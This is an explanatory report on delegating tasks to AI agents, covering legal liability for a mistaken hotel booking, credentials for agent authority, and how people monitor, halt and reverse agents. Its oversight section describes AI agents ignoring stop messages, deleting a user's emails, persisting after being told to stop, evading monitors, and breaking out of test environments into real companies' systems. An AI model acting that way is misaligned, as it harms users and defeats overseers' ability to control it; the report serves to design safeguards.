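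If the traveller and the hotel are in California, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which the state has adopted, makes the agents' agreement valid in principle. It also lets an individual cancel an order made by mistake if the other side's electronic agent gave no opportunity to correct it. But the rule covers an error "made by the individual", and no court has decided whether that includes an error by the individual's own AI agent. California courts can also cancel a contract for a one-sided mistake, but usually only if enforcing it would be extremely unfair, which would be hard to show for an overpriced hotel room.

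The best remedy in California is a cancellation rule that applies whether or not AI was involved. Since July 2024, hotels have had to let guests cancel without penalty within 24 hours of the booking being confirmed, if they booked at least 72 hours before check-in. A traveller who cancels in time can recover the full payment without proving who made the mistake. After that, the traveller would depend on a contract claim against the assistant's provider, and the provider's terms of service may restrict that claim. The provider could not use the AI's autonomy as a defence, but the traveller would still have to prove a breach.

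| Party | Germany | California |
|---|---|---|
| Traveller | Probably has to honour the booking if the agents are tools; may escape through mistake or the order-button rule | Probably has to honour it, unless the 24-hour cancellation right applies |
| Assistant's provider | Liable for its own fault, and for the search company's if it promised to make the booking | Liable if it broke its contract, subject to its terms of service |
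| Search company | May owe the assistant's provider, or the hotel if it acted without authority | Much the same |
| Hotel chain | Not liable for accurate terms, but may lose the sale under the order-button rule | Not liable for accurate terms, but must accept a timely cancellation |
| Payment provider | May have to refund a charge above what the payer could expect | Probably owes nothing, since the token suggests authority |
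| Model developer | Probably not liable for a purely financial loss | Probably not liable for a purely financial loss |

In both places, the traveller would have a stronger case if they could prove that the assistant was authorised to book only a refundable room under 600 euros, and that the hotel or payment provider could have checked this before the charge.

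## How can an agent prove who it acts for and what it may do?

An agent can present credentials, which are digitally signed statements that the other party checks before acting. Proving identity is easier than proving authority, because companies have long exchanged such credentials between ordinary programs. Methods for proving authority are less developed. A typical credential shows that a person once gave an agent access to an account, but not that the person wants it to make a particular purchase. No widely used standard yet preserves the limits a person sets when a task passes through agents from several companies.

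### Four claims to prove

A hotel chain might want to know which agent is contacting it, who is responsible for that agent, what it may do, and whether anyone has checked how it works. Chan and colleagues propose separate infrastructure for three of these: agent IDs, identity binding and certification. They treat authority mainly as something a certificate could describe, such as an agent's level of autonomy. But what an agent may buy changes with every instruction, so that authority needs separate proof.

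An **agent ID** identifies one instance of an agent, meaning a running copy with its own user, tools and memory. Thousands of travellers' assistants may run on the same model, and a hotel that has trouble with one needs a way to block it without blocking the rest. An agent card cannot do this, because it describes a service and not the copy handling a given job. An ID can also link an agent to any helpers it creates, which would expose someone who splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces.

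**Identity binding** connects an agent, or its actions, to a person or company that the law recognises. Someone first verifies the person's identity, then links it to the agent. Chan and colleagues compare this to a car's number plate, from which a passer-by learns nothing about the driver but the authorities can find the owner. A trusted intermediary could likewise hold the traveller's name and release it only in a dispute. One agent may have several parties behind it, such as an employee, the employer and an insurer.

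**Certification** means that an agent's deployer, an auditor or somebody else makes statements about how the agent works. A certificate might list the tools the agent can use, or state that it deletes sensitive data after each job. The counterparty has to check both that the statement is true and that the certificate belongs to the agent it is dealing with. Chan and colleagues want certificates to cover only what anyone can feasibly know. For example, an auditor can confirm that an agent has no payment tool, but nobody can yet guarantee that an agent with one will never overspend.

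| Question | Proof | What it could tell the hotel | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which agent is this? | Agent ID | This is the same agent that cancelled three bookings last week | Whether its owner is honest |
| Who stands behind it? | Identity binding | A known company or person can answer for the booking | Whether they approved this booking |
| What may it do? | Delegated authority | It may book one refundable room for less than 600 euros | Whether the room suits the traveller |
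| Has anyone checked it? | Certification | An auditor found that it deletes passport details after use | Whether it still does so after an update |

In the original hotel booking, the hotel could answer only part of the second question because it knew the search company but not the traveller.

### Why access tokens are not enough

Many services give agents access through OAuth 2.0, the system behind buttons that connect an app to someone's calendar or bank. It works as follows:

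1. The assistant sends the traveller to the payment service's own login page.
2. The traveller logs in and sees the permissions that the assistant wants, called scopes, such as "make payments".
3. If the traveller agrees, the service gives the assistant an access token, usually with a second token for renewing it.
4. The assistant attaches the access token to each request, and the service checks that it is genuine, in date and broad enough for the request.

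The assistant never learns the traveller's password, and the traveller can withdraw access without changing it. This is much safer than handing over the password. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the American standards agency NIST, describes password sharing as a common way to give agents access.

However, the token records only what the traveller agreed to at the login page. Suppose they connected the assistant three weeks ago and approved "make payments". Today they ask for a refundable room under 600 euros, and the agents try to pay 900 euros for a non-refundable one. The payment service approves the charge because the token is genuine, unexpired and covers payments. The service has no access to the traveller's conversation with the assistant, which is the only place today's instruction exists.

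This matters less for conventional software. A program that pays a monthly electricity bill will do the same job three weeks later, so the original consent still describes it fairly well. An agent may get a different job every hour. In discussing a draft standard for agents, NHIMG, which writes about software identities, similarly says that the limits of an agent's authority may change with the task or the user's intent, so a delegation has to record who authorised it, what it allows and when it ends.

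Another, older weakness is that many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. NIST warns that people leave them unprotected in settings files and logs. One remedy is for the agent to sign each request with a secret key, so that a stolen token is useless without the key. In September NIST (2026) issued final guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. Better protection would not have helped the traveller, though, because nobody stole the payment token. The assistant gave it to the search company, which used it.

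Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension, comes closer to a solution. It replaces a broad scope with detailed fields, which could include an amount, a currency and a payee. The assistant could request a new token for each booking, capped at 600 euros. The traveller would then have to approve each request or let the assistant's provider set the limits. The token still works only at the service that issued it. Chan and colleagues note that an OAuth token cannot link an agent's activity across counterparties, or link the agent to other agents it creates.

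### A chain in which authority can only shrink

Delegation is safer when each company can add conditions but none can remove them. If A₀ is the set of purchases that the traveller allows, and A₁, A₂ and A₃ are the sets that remain after each handover, the rule is:

A₃ ⊆ A₂ ⊆ A₁ ⊆ A₀

Each set lies inside the one before it, or equals it. Security engineers call this attenuation. In the hotel case it might look like this:

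| Handover | Conditions added | What the recipient may arrange |
|---|---|---|
| Traveller to assistant | One room in the chosen city, on fixed dates, refundable, under 600 euros | Any room that fits |
| Assistant to search agent | Expires at midnight | Any room that fits, today only |
| Search agent to booking agent | Payment to this hotel chain only | One such room at this chain, today only |
| Booking agent to payment service | None | A charge that meets every condition above |

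The conditions need protection from a careless or dishonest company in the middle. Macaroons, a type of token that researchers at Google and elsewhere described in 2014, provide it with a chain of keyed hashes. Such a hash is a short code that anyone with the key can calculate from a message but nobody can work backwards from. The payment service keeps a secret key K and creates the first code, s₀. Each condition then produces a new code, with the previous code as its key:

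s₀ = H(K, token number)

s₁ = H(s₀, "under 600 euros")

s₂ = H(s₁, "refundable")

s₃ = H(s₂, "payable to this hotel chain only")

The assistant receives s₀, adds the traveller's two conditions, and gives the search agent the list of conditions with s₂. The search agent can add a condition by calculating s₃. To delete "refundable", it would need s₁, which it never received and cannot derive from s₂. When the payment service receives the token, it recalculates every code from K and the list of conditions, and rejects the token if the last code does not match the one in the token.

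Suppose the search company's software again loses both conditions, and its agent accepts the 900-euro room. The token still contains both conditions because no language model rewrites it. The payment service compares the price with the token's 600-euro limit and refuses the charge.

The refund condition is harder to enforce. A payment service normally receives an amount and a recipient, not the terms of a room. If the same room had cost 590 euros, it would have passed the price check. The hotel's booking system has the terms and could reject the booking, or the hotel could sign a statement of its cancellation terms for the payment service to compare with the token. A dishonest hotel might sign a false statement, but that would give the traveller strong evidence in a dispute. Both checks need a shared definition of "refundable", such as a full refund to the original card until 18:00 on the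 day before arrival.

A limit on each charge also does not limit the total. If the search agent sent copies of the token to three hotels and each charged 590 euros, every charge would pass and the traveller would pay 1,770 euros. No hotel can detect the copies by itself, so the payment service has to keep a central record, either by marking the token as used after one purchase or by keeping a running total.

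It would be better for the hotel to check the agent's authority before confirming the booking. If the payment service refuses the charge afterwards, the hotel may still argue that it has a contract. With the macaroon above, the hotel would have to ask the payment service, since only that service has K. Other designs use public-key signatures, which the hotel could check itself.

### Where a signed authorisation would have stopped the charge

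Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, applies similar ideas to shopping. It adds signed purchase authorisations, called mandates, to exchanges over A2A or MCP. Its first version handles a purchase differently depending on whether the user is present to approve it.

If the traveller is present, the hotel signs an offer listing the room, price and terms. The traveller's device displays the offer, and the traveller signs it to approve the purchase. The traveller would have seen the 900-euro price on the screen and could have refused.

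If the traveller is away, they sign their conditions in advance, with an expiry time. The agent can then buy something that meets those conditions without asking again. Google gave price limits as an example of a condition, and its first data format had a field for whether the purchase must be refundable.

In the hotel case, an advance authorisation could have blocked the purchase at the booking agent. That agent would have received the traveller's signed conditions along with the search agent's shortened request, and could have seen that its last room did not qualify. If it had ignored the conditions, the payment service could still have declined the charge because no authorisation covered it. This second check would work only if the payment service required an authorisation. If it also accepted the old token, which had no spending limit, the hotel could use that instead.

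A signature also preserves mistakes made before signing. When the assistant turns the traveller's request into conditions, it might wrongly write "under 900 euros". If the traveller approves this without reading it, every later check will pass, and the signature will make the mistake harder to dispute. Vague wishes are also difficult to check, because ordinary software can compare a price with a limit, but a person or a language model has to interpret a condition such as "somewhere quiet".

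### How card networks recognise agents

The card networks have started with the more limited problem of helping shops tell legitimate shopping agents from scrapers and fraudsters. Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol, developed with the internet company Cloudflare, in October 2025. A Visa-approved agent signs its requests to a shop's website, and the shop checks the signature against the agent's published key. The signature covers the web address and a short time window, so a thief cannot reuse it at another shop or after it expires. It also indicates whether the agent is browsing or paying. The protocol builds on Web Bot Auth, the scheme that lets bots identify themselves to websites.

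Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, registers agents and gives them payment tokens in place of card numbers. Each token is tied to one agent, so another program cannot simply take it and spend with it. In March 2026, Mastercard and Google published Verifiable Intent, a format for a signed record of what a customer authorised.

If the search agent had been on Visa's list, the hotel would have known it was dealing with an approved agent and might have felt safer accepting 900 euros from it, but that alone would not have helped the traveller. The networks' main advantage is that they already have contracts with banks, a way to resolve disputed charges, and the power to exclude an agent that misbehaves. This is federated governance, and it works only for agents and shops that join.

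Many agents remain outside such schemes because they use their owners' logins. NIST accepts that companies have little or no control over the identities of consumers' agents and may struggle to tell them from people. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, is looking at agent credentials linked to a user's identity, but NIST says this work is at an early stage. NIST also expects people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is the easy one. That seems right, since a shopper has little reason to set up a new credential if their password still works.

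### What NIST has and has not settled

The most prominent public work on standards in the United States comes from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds working examples of security systems from commercial products. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) describes a possible project to apply existing identity standards to agents. Besides OAuth, it considers SPIFFE, which gives each running program its own cryptographic identity, and SCIM, which creates and removes identities across many systems.

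They asked how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how a company can grant only the necessary permissions when it cannot predict what the agent will need. They also asked how to bind an agent's actions to a human's approval so that nobody can later deny it. These questions fit the hotel case well, but the project's first phase does not, because it covers agents inside an enterprise and leaves out external agents from untrusted sources. The list of candidate standards includes MCP but not A2A.

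The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the notice for Galluzzo's November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). Two industry groups, the Cybersecurity Coalition and the Better Identity Coalition, wanted records of who is behind an agent, the limits of its authority and the context of each transaction. Kotz, summarising their comments, adds that auditors should be able to review these records. A separate NIST consultation on agent security drew similar requests. *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (Technology Policy Institute, 2026) lists agent identity and narrowly limited credentials among the most frequent.

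NIST has since published advice in stages. The August post warned against shared passwords, long-lived tokens and overly broad permissions. On 27 October Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, followed with ten tenets for the systems that manage agents' identities. These are blog posts, so companies can ignore them without breaking any rule. The eventual aim is a practice guide with a working example that companies can copy. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's web page, offers the concept paper and a summary of the comments but no such guide. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the page's term for AI.)

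The US government has the same problem with its own agents. In August, Doug Cossa, a senior US intelligence official, said it had no unified system across agencies for establishing an agent's identity (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026).

Delegation through several agents remains unsolved. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, warns that problems start when one agent creates a second that calls a third, and it interprets NIST's paper as leaving this question open. Booth and colleagues asked more generally how to handle an agent that acts "on behalf of" someone. NHIMG explains that the usual OAuth pattern can represent one party acting for another, but that identity, accountability and the limits of authority can become disconnected from one another over a longer chain.

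Under OAuth's rules for exchanging tokens, a token can name the traveller, the agent now acting and the agents that acted before it. But the 2020 standard requires a service to base its decision on the traveller and the current agent alone. The payment service could therefore see that the search agent had taken part, but could not take this into account when deciding whether to allow the payment.

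NIST points to Transaction Tokens, a draft standard meant to carry the details of an authorisation along a chain and narrow the authorisation at each step. But the draft is designed for systems within one trusted domain, such as a single company's internal services. The hotel case involves four companies, which may each trust a different token issuer. South's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* treats repeated delegation in changing networks of agents as a separate use case from trust between organisations, but the hotel booking needs both.

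Most of the remaining difficulty is in getting the four companies to agree, since the cryptography for narrowing authority is more than ten years old. They would have to accept the same issuers, use the same definition of "refundable" and decide who checks each condition. They would also need a way to cancel a credential after copies had passed down the chain. The easiest solution is a short expiry time, which suits a hotel booking but not a job that takes weeks.

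Common rules could come from the AI Agent Standards Initiative, a wider programme that NIST launched in February 2026 to encourage industry-led standards and help agents work together. The website Meta Intelligence reported that NIST planned to release the first version of an AI Agent Interoperability Profile in the last quarter of 2026. NIST has not publicly confirmed that date, and there was no sign of the profile by early December.

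### Objections to identifying agents

Critics' most obvious worry about agent IDs is the loss of anonymity, since people sometimes have good reasons to act without giving their names. Chan and colleagues mention whistleblowers, people at risk of harassment and those who want to express unpopular ideas. An agent ID could also help an attacker, who might learn from leaked records which agents handle large payments and which websites they visit, then plant a prompt injection on those sites.

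An agent can often prove what matters without naming its principal. It could show only that it acts for a real person, while an intermediary holds that person's name. In the hotel case, the hotel will need a guest's name at check-in, but the search company only needs to know that someone has authorised a booking. This protection is imperfect because criminals can break into the intermediary and governments can pressure it. Chan and colleagues therefore accept that identity binding will not suit every use of agents. Reading a public web page seems a poor reason to require it.

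The cost of joining could **exclude small developers**. A start-up may struggle to pay for an audit or win approval from a card network, and an individual developer may be unable to do either. If hotels served only approved agents, travellers would have to choose among a few large companies' assistants.

Basic identification can be cheap. Websites once had to buy the certificates that prove control of a domain, but the non-profit Let's Encrypt has issued them free since 2015. Fraudsters use them too, so a stronger argument is that agents with narrow authority need less certification. If an unknown developer's agent holds an authorisation for one refundable room under 600 euros, the hotel can check that authorisation even if it doesn't trust the developer. Audits could then be limited to agents with access to medical records or large sums of money.

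**Issuers could also become too powerful.** An issuer that decides which agents are trustworthy can shut out a competitor, charge high fees or vet agents badly. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies but often checked nothing. A 2009 study by Benjamin Edelman found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without. One likely reason is that a certificate is most valuable to a site that struggles to win trust in other ways.

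Open formats would let several issuers compete. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (April 2026) presented one such framework, which extends open identity standards to the protocols that agents use. But hotels would not have to accept every issuer that uses a shared format, and most will probably choose the few that their payment companies recommend. Chan and colleagues suggest supervising certifiers and making them disclose how they work. The web offers a partly encouraging precedent. In 2018 the main browsers stopped trusting certificates from Symantec, then one of the largest issuers, because it had broken the rules for issuing them, but only a handful of browser companies had the power to punish it.

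Finally, **a verified agent can still misbehave**. Box Commons' *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, submitted to NIST, argues that an agent's identity is incomplete without evidence that it behaves safely, and that sensitive work should require a safety certificate. Box Commons promotes standards for certifying agents, so it stands to gain if NIST agrees. Its premise is still sound, as NIST itself warns that an agent with strictly limited permissions may look for software flaws or forgotten passwords to get around them.

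A safety certificate would be useful where an auditor can test the relevant behaviour, but a new model or new instructions could make it out of date within days. Limits that a separate service enforces still apply after such changes. If the search agent chose the hotel that paid it the highest commission, the traveller might get a poor room, but could cancel for a refund and would know which company to complain to.

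## How can people supervise and stop agents that act faster than they do?

People cannot check every step of an agent that acts in seconds. They have to decide beforehand which actions software should allow or block, and personally review only the few that could do lasting damage. A company can do this fairly well with its own agents. When the agents belong to several companies, each company can stop only its own, and undoing a completed deal requires the other side's cooperation.

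Chan and colleagues use the term oversight layer for a monitor that detects when an agent needs outside intervention, together with an interface through which someone can intervene. That someone may be the user, a manager or a trusted automated system. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, points out that each actor controls different layers of an agent's security, and recommends matching guidance to those layers. When the agents belong to different organisations, the division looks roughly like this:

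| Mechanism | What one organisation can do alone | What depends on others |
|---|---|---|
| Limits set in advance | Restrict its own agents' tools, spending and lifespan | Enforcing limits on a counterparty agent |
| Approval | Hold its own agent's action until a person decides | The counterparty has to wait for the answer |
| Monitoring | Watch its own agents and the messages they receive | Seeing a pattern that spans several organisations |
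| Agent channels | Open or close a channel on its own service | Visiting agents have to use it |
| Suspension | Stop its own agents and refuse requests from others | Stopping a counterparty agent |
| Reversal | Undo changes in its own systems | Recovering money, goods or data |
| Notice | Warn its own customers | Learning of harm elsewhere |

### Limits set in advance

Limits set in advance can keep up with a fast agent because nobody has to make a decision while it is acting. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends giving agents only the access that a task requires and, where possible, letting them reach only approved network addresses through a monitored gateway. The agencies also tell operators to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations, which is a good reason to enforce limits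 in software that the agent cannot change.

Reid and colleagues add hard caps on how often an agent acts, how much it spends in total and how many helper agents it creates. Suppose a faulty travel assistant keeps retrying a booking that it wrongly believes has failed. With a cap of three bookings an hour, it could buy three rooms in the first hour instead of hundreds. The right cap is hard to choose, though, because a travel agency's assistant may need to rebook forty people after a cancelled flight.

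A new limit also has to reach an agent that has already started work. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then realises during several days of negotiation that it meant $10,000. It lowers the limit in its own system, but the agent checked its authority only once, at the start, and closes a deal above $10,000. The company could have prevented this by making the agent check again before committing. The supplier had no way to check the limit because it had no access to the buyer's internal system. A signed spending limit would let the supplier check, but the buyer would then also have to cancel the old authorisation when it lowered the limit.

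### Approval of selected actions

Human approval is most useful for actions that are expensive or hard to reverse, such as paying for a non-refundable room. The number of reviewers a service needs is:

reviewers = interactions × share escalated × minutes per case ÷ minutes each reviewer works

If a service escalates 2% of its daily interactions and each case takes five minutes, the results are as follows:

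| Interactions a day | Cases to review | Hours of review | Reviewers, at eight hours each | Reviewers, at six hours each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 200 | 16.7 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 167 | 20.8 | 27.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 1,667 | 208 | 278 |

At 10,000 interactions, two full-time reviewers are enough if each works 20 minutes more than the usual eight hours. At 100,000, the service needs about 21. The six-hour column is more realistic because people take breaks and attend meetings, but it still doesn't account for weekends or sudden rushes.

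A growing service will be tempted to keep its two reviewers rather than hire more. At 100,000 interactions, they would have 30 seconds for each escalated case. The service could instead escalate only 0.2% of interactions, but it would then stop checking nine-tenths of the cases it used to consider risky.

People do not always review an agent's plans well, even when they have time. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people working with an agent on six everyday tasks in a simulation, including booking a flight and paying by credit card. The study varied how much people were involved in planning and in execution. The agents did well when the plan was good and people stepped in where necessary, but people too easily trusted plans that only looked plausible. A traveller could likewise approve "find a refundable room, then pay" without noticing that the agent has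 no way to check the refund terms.

Everyday use also provides evidence that people approve requests out of habit. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) that users of its coding agent approved 93% of its requests for permission. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure does not prove that users were careless, but someone who approves nearly every request has little reason to read the next one closely.

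Many users eventually stop answering such requests. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic found that new users of the same product let it approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is reasonable for code, which a programmer can usually restore to an earlier version, but much less suitable for a purchase, which may be complete before anyone can interrupt.

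Reid and colleagues recommend that providers test their reviewers by slipping known bad requests into the queue and counting how many they stop. The share of correct decisions is not enough to judge reviewers by, because if 4 of 200 escalated requests are bad, a reviewer who approves everything is right 98% of the time but stops none of the bad ones. The provider can then compare the test result with how many bad requests reviewers stop when they have plenty of time. If the workload exceeds what people can handle, the provider should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or hire more reviewers. Reid and colleagues also suggest leaving some decisions entirely to people, so that reviewers keep the skills they need to spot mistakes.

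An approval step run by one company works only if the other company waits for the answer. The assistant's provider can delay a booking until the traveller approves it, but the hotel may sell its last room in the meantime. The hotel could offer to keep the room for a few minutes, though it might lose a sale on a busy night.

Companies may also have commercial reasons not to ask users for approval. Chan and colleagues warn that AI companies could hesitate to let users restrict activities that earn the company money, such as purchases. A provider that takes a commission on each booking its assistant makes has less reason to ask the traveller to confirm.

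### Automated monitoring

Software has to do most of the monitoring when people cannot keep up. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) reports that Chris Painter, president of METR, which evaluates AI models, told Congress that leading developers had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain models under test, because of the volume of data. Experts told CyberScoop, which published Johnson's article, that a combination of human oversight, technical controls and AI systems works best.

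Anthropic's automatic mode for its coding agent uses a second model to check the agent's actions and block those that seem to exceed what the user asked for. In Anthropic's tests, this monitor wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of a sample of 52 real cases in which the agent had overreached. At the first rate, 10,000 ordinary actions would produce about 40 false alarms, which one person could review in a morning. The sample of 52 is small and comes entirely from coding, but with a miss rate that high, a company would be unwise to make such a monitor its only safeguard on large payments.

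A monitor may repeat the agent's mistakes even if it runs on a different model. Kim and colleagues, cited by Reid and colleagues, compared more than 350 language models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

Some monitors read the agent's written reasoning as well as its actions. This can reveal a bad plan before the agent carries it out, if the agent acts on the reasoning it writes down. Reid and colleagues advise against using the monitor's scores to train the agent, because the agent could learn to hide its plans. A company can generally read this reasoning only for its own agents.

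A marketplace or payment service handles transactions for many companies, so it can more easily see a pattern spread across several of them than any single company can. A federation can require its members to contribute data for this kind of monitoring, but in an open environment there may be nobody to collect it.

### Separate channels for agent traffic

An agent channel separates agents' traffic on a service from everyone else's. Chan and colleagues say one could be built as a special interface for agents or as dedicated infrastructure, such as a reserved block of internet addresses. Similarly, payment companies isolate the systems that handle card data, and home routers offer guest networks that restrict unfamiliar devices.

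The main benefit of a separate agent channel comes in an emergency. If self-spreading instructions were passing between travel agents' software, a hotel chain could close its agent channel while people kept booking through the website. In normal times, the hotel could use the channel to apply rules only to agents, such as a cancellation period on every purchase. A plain interface also has fewer places to hide a prompt injection than a web page, although text fields can still contain one.

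The hotel can run such a channel by itself, but it cannot make agents use it. In 2025 Chan and colleagues observed that agents had trouble with websites built for people, and warned that there might be little time to encourage separate channels. Consumer agents such as Muse and Dots now browse ordinary websites, so a hotel has to offer some advantage for using the channel, such as faster responses or higher request limits.

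The hotel could also slow down visitors that click faster than a person could, which Chan and colleagues say would in effect create a channel for agents. Slowing visitors down this way would miss an agent that works at human speed in its owner's browser. If the hotel closed its official channel in an emergency, some of the agents it turned away would probably try the website instead.

### Suspending an agent

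An owner who notices a problem may still be unable to stop the agent by messaging it. In February 2026, Meta's alignment director watched an OpenClaw agent delete emails from the director's inbox. By the director's account, messages sent from a phone telling the agent to stop had no effect, and the director had to run to the computer it was working on.

Reid and colleagues describe another case, from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several developers share a digital environment. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, and a Claude agent created an empty file with a matching name. Four agents then spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Each agent spent more than eight hours on the search before a human ended it.

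Reviewers therefore need controls that work whether or not the model cooperates, such as a way to halt the harness or withdraw the model's access to tools. In an abstract that NIST (2026) published for an event on AI incidents, Kyriakos Lambros argues that containment has to act on an agent's permissions, not on network segments. Disconnecting a computer, for example, does not cancel a payment token that another company's agent already holds.

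In the hotel case, suppose the traveller notices the mistake while the search agent is still negotiating, and the assistant's provider immediately shuts down the assistant. The search agent carries on because it already has the job and the token. A2A lets the assistant ask the search agent to cancel, but the assistant can't send that request once it has been shut down. A safer shutdown would first withdraw the token and send cancellation requests down the chain, then stop the assistant.

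Reid and colleagues recommend that an agent pass a shutdown signal to any helpers it has created, and that helpers expire after a fixed time in case the signal fails. Both measures work within one company, but another company's agent can ignore the signal, and that company's server controls whether a task can still be cancelled. In the hotel case, it would be best to call the payment service, because it could block the charge whatever the agents had agreed.

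Companies that deal with each other regularly can arrange suspension in advance. Reid and colleagues recommend that members of a federation agree on a joint response to data leaks before one happens. A similar agreement about stopping agents would need to settle at least four points:

- **Who may request a halt**, and how the other company checks that the request is genuine. Otherwise, an attacker could shut down a business with a forged message.
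- **How quickly the other company must act.** Agents trade at night, so someone has to be reachable then, or software has to carry out the halt.
- **What happens to unfinished transactions.** If the hotel's agent stops after taking the payment but before making the reservation, the traveller has neither the money nor the room.
- **Who decides to restart.** The US practices call for checking and strengthening containment first, and Johnson reports that they want executives personally involved in such decisions.

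The US practices also recommend drills, which would show whether the telephone number in the agreement still works.

A marketplace can install automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. These might slow all agents when prices start to swing, then pause them if the swings continue. Reid and colleagues suggest keeping the exact trigger secret so that agents cannot learn to stay just below it. Separate platforms have no agreed way to halt agents together. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if its halt interrupted other companies' business, so an operator that fears a lawsuit may wait too long to act.

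### Reversing what an agent has done

Undoing an agent's action within one company can be as simple as restoring a saved copy of a database. Undoing a deal with another company is harder because the other side begins to act on it. After an agent books a hotel room, for example, the hotel may have turned away another guest, and the traveller's money is in the hotel's account.

**A clearance period** postpones the point at which a deal becomes final. In the hotel case, it could work like this:

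1. The agents agree on a room, and the hotel holds it for an hour without charging the card.
2. Both agents issue a statement of the terms in a fixed format, including "900 euros" and "non-refundable".
3. The assistant's software compares the statement with the traveller's request, finds that it doesn't match, and alerts the traveller.
4. The traveller rejects the booking, and the hotel releases the room.

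No refund is needed because no money has moved. Reid and colleagues recommend both the delay and the matching statements. The buyer cannot create the delay alone, so the hotel, the payment service or a marketplace has to offer it.

The review period also has to be long enough for reviewers to clear the queue. Two reviewers who spend five minutes on each case can handle 24 cases an hour. If 60 suspicious bookings arrive together and the hotel allows 30 minutes for review, they will check only 12, and the other 48 will become final unless the service rejects unreviewed bookings by default.

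**A cancellation window** lets the buyer withdraw after paying, as California's 24-hour rule for hotel bookings does. It gives a slow reviewer more time, but the seller has to refund the money if the buyer cancels. Chan and colleagues expect sellers to resist this because frequent cancellations make demand hard to predict. A hotel could reasonably charge a small cancellation fee, especially since free cancellation encourages assistants to reserve several rooms and choose later.

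Easy reversal can also make people careless. If someone else bears the losses from mistakes, developers have less reason to build good oversight and users less reason to pay attention. Chan and colleagues suggest treating reversal as a form of insurance, where the user pays premiums or a share of the loss. They also imagine a narrower arrangement in which two parties agree to reverse a deal only if an independent party finds that one agent manipulated the other. That would protect honest sellers from buyers who change their minds, but it would not have helped this traveller, because nobody manipulated the search agent.

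Some harms can only be compensated. A hotel can return 900 euros, but nobody can reverse an injury caused by a robot under an agent's control. Leaked information is almost as hard to undo, because even if the recipient promises to delete it, the sender can rarely confirm that no copy remains. Limits and prior approval are far more useful than a right to cancel for actions that could cause such harms.

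### Notice to those affected, and the 2026 testing incidents

A company often learns that its agent has caused harm elsewhere only if the other party reports it. Such reports are especially useful for agents that people run on their own computers, which no provider monitors.

Chan and colleagues suggest that agents could report incidents. The recipient would need to filter out false reports, which attackers could send in large numbers to distract from a real incident. Companies may also stay silent to protect their reputations. Confidential reporting, as in aviation, could make them more willing to share what went wrong, but the people affected would still need a direct warning.

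In 2026, models from several developers entered outside organisations' systems while being tested. OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face, and between 30 July and 9 September Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) reports that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

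Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a test (CNN, August 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Google confirmed similar incidents involving Gemini and three companies (The Indian Express, September 2026, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*). Johnson reports that many researchers at the leading developers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer.

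### What official guidance recommends

Three sets of voluntary official guidance from 2026 deal with different stages of the problem. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January. The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) then published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. The US practices for incident response appeared in October, after the testing incidents.

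| Guidance | Main audience | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework | Organisations that deploy agents | Limits and approval points chosen before deployment, with people accountable for them |
| Five Eyes guidance | Organisations that adopt agents | Low-risk tasks first, narrow access, and the ability to contain and reverse mistakes |
| US practices | Organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents | Preparing for, detecting, stopping and reporting incidents |

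Singapore's framework is the most useful of the three for deciding when an agent should ask a person. It recommends approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as payments, and regular checks that human oversight works. The Five Eyes agencies are more cautious about deployment and advise organisations to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency. A hotel chain that followed both would probably give its booking agent narrow powers and a cancellation period before it considered hiring reviewers.

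The US practices give the fullest guidance on responding to incidents, but they cover only "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits an operator has set. Their examples include unauthorised financial transactions, so a series of bookings above travellers' limits might qualify. If a prompt injection had caused the same bookings, the travellers would lose the same amount, but NIST, NSA and CISA would treat the agent's actions as instructed, and so not as the primary cause of such an incident.

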